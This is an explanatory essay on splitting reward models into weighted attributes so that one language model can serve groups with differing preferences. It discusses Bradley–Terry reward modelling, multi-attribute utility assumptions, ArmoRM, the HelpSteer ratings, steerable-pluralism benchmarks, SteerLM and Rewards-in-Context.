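# Splitting human preferences into attributes so that one AI model can serve groups that disagree

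## How a preference is split into attributes, and what must be true for this to help

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. Usually they show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a second model that scores responses, and they train the language model to produce responses that score well. A single score works when people broadly agree about what makes a good answer. When they disagree, a response that half of them love and half dislike can get the same score as one that leaves everyone indifferent.

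A different approach scores each response separately on several attributes, such as directness, caution or humour, and lets each person or group decide how much weight each attribute gets. People who want blunt answers and people who want careful ones can then share the same scores and the same model, and differ only in their weights. This helps if groups do differ mainly in this way, if one model can follow each group's weights, and if somebody can draw up the list of attributes fairly, but none of these conditions is obviously true.

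### From comparisons to a single score

The standard procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the scoring model inside it is the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how the comparisons produce it. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and picks one. The reward model r assigns each response a number, and training adjusts those numbers until the gaps between them match how often people pick one response over the other. The link between gaps and picks is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

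P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards should each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two points higher should win about 88%. For every recorded choice, training adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward, and it grows as the rejected response's reward rises above the chosen one's.

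The formula carries assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two: that only the difference between rewards matters, and that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that both fail in practice. For groups that disagree, though, the more important feature is something missing from the formula. It has no symbol for the person who made the choice. Developers normally fit one reward model to everyone's judgments without recording who gave them, which is pooled training, and as Halpern and colleagues put it, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. (It also amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, that nobody chose.)

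*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A developer who cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority's response, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each response as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

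Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same 51% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. The gap would be identical if every person were almost indifferent and picked the first response 51% of the time, so the reward model cannot distinguish a sharply divided population from a nearly indifferent one. Later training can then magnify the gap. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β favours high-reward responses more strongly. With β at 100, a gap of 0.04 turns an even split between the two responses into roughly 98 to 2.

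If the 51% and the 49% hold firm views, a model that learns who the user is before choosing a response can satisfy everyone, while a model that doesn't can satisfy at most 51% of people. However, Barreto and colleagues also show that where users all agree, a model built to tell them apart may need more data to reach the same accuracy. Park, Liu and Kong (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance, because a pooled model misrepresents individuals but a separate model for each person has much less data to learn from.

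### Shared scores, separate weights

Splitting the reward into attributes is a way to soften that trade-off. Everyone's data can go into learning the attribute scores, and only the weights belong to a particular group. For group g, the reward is a weighted sum:

r_g(x,y) = Σ_k w_gk s_k(x,y)

Here s_k(x,y) is the score of response y on attribute k, and w_gk is the weight that group g gives to that attribute. The scores have no subscript g because every group shares them.

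Suppose the attributes are directness and balance. Response P scores 9 on directness and 3 on balance, and response Q scores 4 and 8.

| Weights (directness, balance) | P | Q | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.2 | P |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 4.8 | 6.8 | Q |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | neither |

P leads by 5 points on one attribute and trails by 5 on the other, so the ranking reverses at the point where directness gets half the weight. If the totals are Bradley–Terry rewards, the first group picks P about 88% of the time and the second picks Q equally often. If the two groups are pooled 51 to 49 without group labels, P wins 50.8% of comparisons, even though nobody in either group is close to indifferent.

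This linear form is the usual way to model varied preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call it standard in theoretical work on RLHF. Engineers also use it today. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes training a single language model to follow any set of weights, so that each user's preferences don't need a separate training run. Decision analysts developed the form long before language models, for choices such as where to put a power station. Edwards wrote about its public uses in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, for a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency.

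According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, weights reflect the trade-offs people would make only if each weight is proportional to the value of one unit on its scale. People don't give that information when they say "directness matters more to me than balance." Suppose raters only use the range from 6 to 8 for directness but the whole range from 1 to 10 for balance. A weight of 0.7 on directness can then move the total by at most 1.4 points, while a weight of 0.3 on balance can move it by 2.7, so the group that asked for directness would get a model governed mostly by balance.

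### What the weighted sum takes for granted

For the formula to represent what people want, the attribute list has to be complete, people have to agree on the scores, and it has to be possible to trade off each attribute without considering the others. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) give a strict version of the first condition, which is that a system meant to take account of everyone affected needs an objective for every aspect that any of them considers relevant. The formula assumes the second condition, because it uses the same score s_k for every group. The third condition is easy to break without noticing.

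It comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in the textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences within it stay the same whatever levels the other attributes are fixed at. If this holds for every subset, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer (2021) state in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, preferences fit an additive formula if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. With only two, as with P and Q, a further condition on how trade-offs at different levels correspond is also necessary.

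The condition can fail for attributes such as confidence and accuracy. Most readers prefer correct answers to sound confident and wrong answers to be hedged, so whether confidence makes a response better or worse depends on its accuracy. No fixed weight on confidence can express that. One fix is to redefine the attribute, for instance as how well the confidence a response sounds matches its accuracy.

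Even mutual preferential independence is not quite enough for the way most people use the additive formula. Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument between the two of them on this point, and Smith at first held that it was enough. Dyer replied that it guarantees that *some* additive formula exists, but that people who score each attribute separately also assume difference independence, which means that a given improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years (and by a term for consumption, held constant here). Preferential independence holds because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if asked which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, with no mention of length, this person would naturally answer 0.6. In the additive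 formula that fits the person's real choices, the halfway point is 0.447.

Adding up the separately rated scales can then give the wrong order. If quality and length are each scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, fifty years at quality 0.2 scores higher than ten years at quality 0.6. The person's own rule gives the opposite order, scoring the fifty years at about 1.4 and the ten years at about 1.9. The same error can occur when annotators rate a response separately for directness, balance and accuracy.

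Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters for real choices by fitting two formulas, one linear and one with squared terms, to individual people's decisions in four datasets. In a study of kidney allocation, the squared terms raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 87.8% to 89.1%. They made prediction worse for choices about food donations and for trolley problems. For language model responses, judged by 2,387 people, they raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.3% but slightly worsened log loss, which penalizes confident errors. When the researchers assumed that the formula with squared terms was true but acted on the linear one, the loss of welfare was never above 4%.

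That is fairly reassuring about curvature but less so about independence. Squared terms let each attribute have increasing or diminishing returns, but the attributes still add up separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried products of attributes, which can capture how one attribute's value depends on another, but only for the trolley problems. The products did not help, but there were 190 of them and a typical participant had made about 69 choices, so overfitting would explain the result whether or not people's values interact. The features for language model responses were also axes learned from text, which already summarize it nonlinearly, so a hand-written list of attributes might do worse.

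Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. For example, a person may insist on a minimum of safety before anything else counts. Vamplew and colleagues note that researchers often use nonlinear formulas because a weighted sum can miss the behaviour people intended. People also refuse to trade some values for any amount of another, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this view is incompatible with combining objectives into one number.

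### Disagreement over weights, scores and the list

Two groups may choose differently between P and Q because they care about different things in the same two responses, as in the table above. In that case, changing the weights solves the problem.

But suppose the second group keeps its weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and doesn't find P unbalanced. Its members would score P at 7 for balance, where the shared scores have 3. By their scores, P is worth 7.6 and beats Q at 6.8, yet the shared scores combined with their true weights would still give them Q. Fitting the weights to their choices makes things worse in a way that is harder to notice. The only weights that reproduce a preference for P put more than half on directness, so the group would start to receive blunt responses its members never asked for. The group needs its own scores for balance, or a definition of balance that both groups accept.

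Groups may also disagree about which attributes belong on the list. A third group might care whether a response treats religious belief with respect, which neither attribute measures. If Q is the more respectful of the two responses, the group's choices will look like a preference for balance, and a heavy weight on balance will serve the group well enough until a response is balanced but contemptuous of religious belief. No setting of the two existing weights can fix this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes a parallel point about systems that combine the outputs of several specialised components, where reweighting cannot restore a perspective that is missing from all of them.

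Lengthening the list is the obvious answer, but Vamplew and colleagues report that most algorithms for pursuing several objectives are efficient only for a small number. Most work considers two to four, they report, whereas a list based on one well-known psychological theory of basic values would need ten.

Comparisons of whole responses are not enough to identify which of the three kinds of disagreement is present, because all three can produce the same pattern of choices. Telling them apart requires ratings of each attribute from each group, and a way for people to name what is missing. Decision analysts have traditionally sent disputes about scores to experts and treated disputes about weights as conflicts of values. That division works for questions like the cooling capacity of a river, but much less well for language, where no expert can settle whether an answer about abortion is balanced.

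### One response each, or one for everyone

Weights are simplest to use when each group can have its own output. A chatbot can give P to one user and Q to another. Park and colleagues treat this case, in which people get different reward models, separately from the case in which a single model has to represent everyone. The second case arises whenever a decision affects many people at once. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules for allocating kidneys, and a hospital cannot use a different rule to suit each citizen.

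If everyone must get the same output, knowing their weights doesn't settle which output to choose. In the population split 51 to 49 between the first two groups in the table, P has an average value of 6.02 and Q 5.98, so a developer who maximises the average picks P. A developer who prioritises the worse-off group picks Q, because the lower of its two values is 5.2 and the lower of P's is 4.8. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of formulas with one parameter that ranges from the first rule to the second, and they caution that the values different people report may not be on a comparable scale.

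Sometimes a compromise exists. A response R that scores 6.5 on both attributes is worth 6.5 to each group and wins under either rule. But R is the wrong response for a user who could have been given P or Q individually, because each group prefers one of them to R.

### Which kind of pluralism this is

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect diverse values. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts an attribute or perspective that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton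 model sets out the positions that people defend. If a steerable model is told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it bases its answer on that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three positions, a distributional model gives the three answers in the same proportions.

Attribute weights serve steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues list the weighted sum among the trade-offs a model could be asked to follow in a test of steerability, and Wu and Bodhwani count explicit trade-off weights as a form of steerability that doesn't require naming a social group. The other two kinds of pluralism do not serve the same purpose. Matching the population's proportions is useful for simulating a survey, but for individual users it is the option in Barreto and colleagues' example that disappoints everybody about half the time. An Overton response already favours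 balance, so people who put 0.7 on directness would rate it lower.

Steerability is also hard to demonstrate, because a model can respond to a change in weights without getting closer to what the group wants. When the weight on directness goes up, for example, the model may become too blunt, or blunt in ways the group dislikes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose measuring how far the model's answers are from those of real members of the group, before and after steering, and counting only a reduction in that distance as success. Even matching answers may not be enough to show steerability. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how language models follow the decision policies of different organisations, reports one domain in which models reached similar accuracy in their outputs but differed widely in how closely they followed the intended process.

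## ArmoRM and the HelpSteer ratings: a reward model built from named attributes

In 2023, two teams trained a separate reward model for each quality they cared about instead of using a single reward. Meta did this for its chat model Llama 2 because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and one reward model can struggle to score both. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the safety model agreed with raters on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with raters 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged for safety risk or the response's safety score fell below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score otherwise. A rule like this can enforce a minimum level of safety, which a weighted sum cannot, but Meta set one threshold for everyone.

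*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined three reward models in a weighted sum. Annotators marked the errors in long answers to factual questions. The researchers then trained one reward model on irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, another on false or unverifiable statements, and another on missing information. Annotators agreed more about these errors than about which of two whole answers was better, which the researchers attributed to the more concrete definitions. Changing the weights produced language models that behaved differently, and the researchers proposed this as a way to serve users with different needs. But they applied the weights during training, so each new set required another training run.

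### How ArmoRM scores a response

ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, scores each response on 19 attributes and uses a small extra network to choose their weights for each prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the model so that people can see why a response gets a high reward and notice, for example, if most of the reward comes from length. The attributes come from public datasets of rated responses.

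| Dataset | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | safety |
| Prometheus | a single score |
| Argilla-Capybara | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | a judge's score |

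An eighth dataset, of mathematical problems, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. The list of attributes reflects what earlier researchers chose to measure, and none of them covers directness, humour or political balance.

Helpfulness appears twice because Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept similar attributes separate when their raters and rubrics (written instructions on what each score means) differed. About 200 people in the United States rated the HelpSteer responses, while OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback ones. Keeping them separate is sensible, but it implies that a helpfulness score depends on who gives it, whereas the weighted sum relies on the assumption that everybody shares one score.

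The scores come from ordinary linear regression. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reads prompt x and response y and converts them into a long list of numbers, h(x,y). Each attribute score is a linear function of that list:

s_k(x,y) = a_k · h(x,y)

Training fits the coefficients a_k by minimising the squared difference between the score and the rating, with all ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. Most responses have ratings for only a few attributes, so the loss includes only those. Ratings also preserve information that comparisons lose. If the data recorded only which response was better, a pair rated 1 and 5 would look the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

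This step trains only the coefficients. The Llama 3 network came from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and stayed frozen, so all 19 scores rely on features shaped by training on pooled preferences. If a quality mattered only to a minority of annotators, h may contain little information about it, and linear regression cannot recover information that h lacks.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. They corrected for this by subtracting some of the verbosity score from each:

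s′_k = s_k − λ_k s_verbosity

They chose each λ_k so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.6 then scores 0.5, while a terser one with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a verbosity of 0.2 scores 0.6 and ranks higher. The deduction is the same for every user, including those who like detail.

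The last part is a gating network, which reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, v_k(x). None is negative, and they add up to 1. The final reward is:

R(x,y) = Σ_k v_k(x) s′_k(x,y)

Safety should get a large weight for a prompt that could easily draw a dangerous answer, and a much smaller one for a maths problem. The gate learns these weights from about a million pairs of responses in ten preference datasets. Its training uses the same Bradley–Terry penalty as an ordinary reward model and leaves the rest of ArmoRM fixed.

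### A benchmark lead in 2024 and what followed

RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, consists of pairs of responses in which one is the right choice. It measures how often a model gives that response the higher reward. In June 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. It is hard to tell how much of ArmoRM's lead over the Bradley–Terry model came from the attributes, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report results for a single-score model trained on exactly the same ratings and pairs.

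Single-score models soon did better than ArmoRM. By October 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had reported one that scored 94.1 on RewardBench's four main categories, where ArmoRM's average was 90.8. Its network was much larger, at 70 billion parameters, but the paper also included a fairer comparison. The same network scored 92.4 when trained to predict all five HelpSteer attributes and 93.0 when trained to predict helpfulness alone, so splitting the reward didn't improve accuracy.

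Attribute scores were easier to interpret, though. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful, whereas rewards from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best single-score model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 and could only be compared between responses to the same prompt. They therefore recommend attribute scores for filtering training data and Bradley–Terry rewards for RLHF. A high RewardBench score also doesn't show whether a reward model can serve people who would choose differently, because each pair in the benchmark has one right answer.

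*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, uses ArmoRM as an example of a multi-attribute model and compares it with Skywork, a single-score model. In Skywork, the difference in reward between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier on average and varied much more between pairs of responses, which *reward-lens* attributes to the gated design.

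Rubric-based rewards apply the same idea without a trained scoring layer. A language model grades each response on a written list of criteria, which developers can change by editing the text. GPT-4 had already rated the UltraFeedback responses in this way. The grades still need weights to become a reward, and if a developer sets the same weights for everyone, a rubric serves groups that disagree no better than ArmoRM does.

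### Why the gate does not serve different groups

In the weighted sum for groups that disagree, each weight w_gk is specific to a group. ArmoRM's weight v_k(x) depends only on the prompt x, so two people who type the same question get the same weights, however much they disagree about what a good answer is.

ArmoRM separates the attributes, but its gate still learns how to weight them from pooled choices. In the earlier example, two groups pooled 51 to 49 chose between the direct response P and the balanced response Q. To match P's narrow lead in the pooled comparisons, the gate would give directness a weight of about 0.503, far from the weight either group would give it. P and Q would then get nearly equal rewards, even if the attribute scores were perfect. The gate could give the groups different weights only if they asked different questions, for instance if almost all prompts on some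 topic came from one group.

To serve both groups, the gate would have to receive a group label along with the prompt, or be replaced by weights that users set themselves. Learning a group's weights would also require choices labelled by group, as in PrefPalette, a study of 45 online communities that includes an ArmoRM-like model among its baselines. Vamplew and colleagues point to a dataset called PRISM, whose participants rated responses on several attributes and reported how important each attribute was to them. However, PRISM is entirely in English and its participants are online workers. The language model would have to change too, because one trained on a single fixed reward behaves the same way for everybody. SteerLM and its successors address this by taking targets or weights as input.

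ArmoRM's scores can already be used without its gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's attributes, such as honesty and safety, using weights the researchers chose. They trained a small language model on the resulting preferences and measured it on five ArmoRM attributes, three of which weren't used in training. But ArmoRM provided the scores for both training and testing, and the weights didn't come from any group of users.

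### How people rated the HelpSteer responses

Five of ArmoRM's attributes come from HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,120 rated responses that Wang, Dong and colleagues built at Nvidia (*HelpSteer*, 2023). Helpfulness is an overall judgment of the response. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means consistent and clear expression. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is how much detail it contains. Raters trained for the task and passed a test on 35 sample responses before scoring the dataset's responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute.

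*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to HelpSteer, has fewer responses but more raters for each. About 1,000 people in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The company managing the raters removed work from people who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers then dropped about another 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were too far apart. These steps removed about half of all the ratings.

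This filtering raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only about 0.43. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues similarly filtered direct comparisons of the same responses, dropping pairs on which raters disagreed widely and the 22% of pairs whose averaged preference rounded to zero.

If there is one true level of helpfulness, these steps remove noise. But *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that raters may also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and a model trained on the filtered data has little chance to learn about those differences. If one group of raters valued detail and another valued brevity, the procedure would tend to discard the cases that showed this difference.

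When the Nvidia team needed a single reward for training, they used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated the right and wrong responses on RewardBench, so in effect they used a benchmark to set the weights for every user.

### What correlated attributes do to the weights

Both HelpSteer papers report how closely each attribute follows helpfulness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

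| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In the original HelpSteer, the other four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²). Coherence correlates fairly strongly with helpfulness but adds almost nothing, because nearly all the information it carries about helpfulness is already in the correctness score.

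This overlap makes weights hard to estimate. Only responses that are high on one attribute and low on the other can show which of the two a person cares about, and such responses are rare when the attributes are strongly correlated. In a linear regression on two attributes with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. For helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, that factor is about 9, so estimating the weights equally well would take about nine times as many judgments, which a small community may never supply.

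Correlated attributes also give users less choice. Suppose one user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness 0.3, and another does the reverse. If both attributes are on a common scale and follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.943 means that the two users would disagree about only about 4% of randomly chosen pairs of responses. If the second attribute were verbosity, which has a correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness, they would disagree about roughly 23%. Users who can already adjust the weight on helpfulness would therefore gain more choice from a control for verbosity than from one for correctness, which would mostly duplicate the helpfulness control.

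Part of the correlation is surely real, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. But some of it may come from the raters.

### When one rating spills over into another

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people can judge attributes separately. They told crowd workers to judge facts regardless of the request, and showed them some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these responses irrelevant but did not change whether their facts were true. The workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, and that it affects how they judge each kind of error.

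Tone had a larger effect. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
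|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Cautious responses may really have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. For each kind of error, the researchers checked 300 responses across five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 responses at most. They also don't claim to be unbiased judges. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

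HelpSteer's raters scored helpfulness alongside the other four attributes, which might also have raised the correlations. When the same people looked for specific errors and then gave an overall score, their overall scores matched those errors more closely than did the scores of people who judged only overall quality.

If correctness ratings depend partly on how confident an answer sounds, a group that weights correctness heavily will get answers that sound surer without necessarily being more accurate. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the error is in the scores. A correction like ArmoRM's deduction for length might help, but it would need a score for assertiveness, and none of the 19 attributes measures that.

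### Choosing a response to fit a target profile

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) used HelpSteer2 to test whether a language model can choose responses for people who want different things. Each of their 500 test questions comes with two rated responses. A target profile sets the desired level, from 0 to 1, of one or more attributes, such as high correctness and low verbosity. The right choice is the response whose human ratings are closest to the profile. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 complete profiles.

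Their method, few-shot comparative regression, works without further training the model. For each attribute, a prompt gives the model a definition, an explanation of the scale and five similar examples with their ratings. The model scores both responses side by side from 0 to 100, writing a sentence of reasoning before each score. A fixed formula then picks the response closest to the profile. Because the profile is used only in this last step, the same scores work for any user.

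Random choice is right about half the time. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method was right 55.2% of the time across all the profiles. On a sample of 50 profiles, some with only one or two attributes, Adams and colleagues averaged five runs and got 59.0% with that model and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter model. When they instead described the profile in the prompt and let the model choose directly, they got 52.0% and 57.2%, respectively. They also tried existing reward models, which ignore the profile. On average, these did about as well as chance, and they matched a profile with every attribute at its maximum far better than one with every attribute at its minimum.

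Accuracy was higher when the profile named fewer attributes. When a profile named all five, direct prompting fell to chance, but comparative regression stayed above chance. Direct prompting also got worse with more attributes on a second benchmark, built from six moral values such as care and authority, but it did not fall to chance. Adams and colleagues think this is because the moral values are less correlated than the HelpSteer2 attributes.

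Correlation also makes many of the HelpSteer2 profiles unrealistic. The full set pairs high correctness with low helpfulness as often as with high helpfulness, although few responses have the first combination and few people would want one that did. The human ratings that define the right choice are also noisy, particularly for coherence and complexity, so even an ideal model would get some choices wrong. But the larger model scored more than 9 points higher than the smaller one, and the stronger models available in 2026 would probably do better still.

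A target also differs from a weight because it specifies how much of an attribute someone wants, not how much the attribute counts. A user can set a verbosity target of 0.5 to request medium length, which a weighted sum cannot represent because it always favours either more or less. But the distance formula treats every attribute in the profile as equally important, so a user who cares a lot about correctness and slightly about length cannot express that. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights and tests with real users to future work.

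## SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context and Personalized Soups: one model that follows chosen weights

The method Adams and colleagues tested picks between two existing responses, so it cannot help a user who would dislike both. A steerable model writes a new response to suit the user. Some researchers build such a model by putting the desired attribute scores or weights into its input and training it to follow them. Others train a separate model for each attribute and blend the models once someone has chosen the weights.

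### Attribute scores in the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) took the input approach in *SteerLM*. They started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had scored each response on 13 attributes, and kept seven: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.

Training had four steps. The researchers first trained a model to predict a response's seven scores, each from 0 to 9. They used this predictor to label all their conversations, including about 349,000 from another dataset that had no human scores. They then wrote the scores into each prompt and trained a language model to reproduce the response that followed. Finally, they prompted this model for responses of the highest quality, scored them with the predictor, and trained the model a second time on the scored responses.

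The third step makes the model steerable by training it on poor responses paired with low quality scores and good responses paired with high ones. The model learns what kind of text goes with each score, so a user can change the response by changing the score. The training uses only ordinary text prediction, which is simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

The labels also made the model better. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 test questions, and a model trained on the Open Assistant conversations without labels got 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. Twelve volunteers also ranked the full model slightly above ChatGPT-3.5. But Dong and colleagues always set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other attributes to 0 in these tests, so the results show that the training produces a good model, but not whether users can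 steer it.

Dong and colleagues tested steering on a smaller scale. They gave the model 100 prompts from conversations that had drawn highly inappropriate responses, and measured the toxicity of its answers with a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. With the toxicity setting at 0, 3, 6 and 9, the average scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Toxicity rose with the setting, but only by 0.04 in total, and more than half of that rise came between settings 0 and 3. For humour they give only two example prompts. When a user asked for a joke with humour set at 6 or below, the model answered that it didn't know any. They suggest that this could suit a formal chatbot, but a user who only wanted a more serious tone would also have got a less helpful answer.

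One reason for weak steering is that nothing in the training checks whether a response has the scores that the prompt requested. Wang and colleagues point this out in *HelpSteer2* and describe a revised method, SteerLM 2.0. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

Here a is the set of requested scores. The ideal steerable model adjusts how often an ordinary model would write each response y to prompt x, in proportion to the chance that a rater would give y those scores. Suppose the ordinary model writes only two responses, equally often, and the chance of getting the requested scores is 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The steerable model should write the first 75% of the time. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains a new model to approximate these proportions.

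SteerLM may also be unstable. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes a reimplementation whose output drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicted the text poorly. The reimplementation gathered feedback and trained differently from the original, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause. Researchers still use the format as a baseline, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026), which trained a SteerLM-style model on 361,018 conversations.

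### Asking for a score and asking for a weight

To request scores, a user has to know which combinations are possible. In the running example, response P scores 9 on directness and 3 on balance, and response Q scores 4 and 8. Both are on the Pareto front, which is the set of responses where no available alternative does better on one attribute without doing worse on another. A response that scored 3 and 7 would not be on the front, because Q scores higher on both attributes. A user who requests 9 and 8 is asking for a combination that no available response achieves, and a user who requests 3 and 7 may get a worse response than the model could have written.

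*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting users choose weights and converting them into target scores. Training begins much as SteerLM's does, except that existing reward models provide the scores and the prompt gives them to one decimal place instead of as whole numbers. Most responses in the data have middling scores, so the model sees few examples near the Pareto front. To make more, the researchers took 20,000 prompts and asked the model for the maximum score on every attribute except one, which got a random target. They scored the responses, threw out any that fell below the 70th percentile on every attribute, and trained the model again.

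When someone uses the model, a formula converts each weight w_i into a target t_i. With N attributes, and with min_i and max_i as the lowest and highest scores in the training data, it is:

t_i = min_i + (max_i − min_i) · min(1, N·w_i)

The table compares these targets with the obvious alternative of making each target proportional to its weight. Targets are percentages of the range.

| Weights (directness, balance) | Proportional targets | Rewards-in-Context targets |
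|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 70%, 30% | 100%, 60% |
| 1, 0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Proportional targets are mediocre on both attributes for a user who cares about them equally, and they gave worse results in Yang and colleagues' tests. The last row shows a problem with both formulas. A weight of 0 means that the user doesn't care about balance, but the prompt specifies the lowest balance in the data. If the attribute were safety, an indifferent user would be requesting an unsafe response.

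Yang and colleagues also tried a third formula, which would turn weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into targets of about 92% and 39%. It produced a very similar front. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, and it is good evidence that the model can reach the same trade-offs either way. But comparing fronts cannot show whether a user who chooses 0.7 gets the right trade-off.

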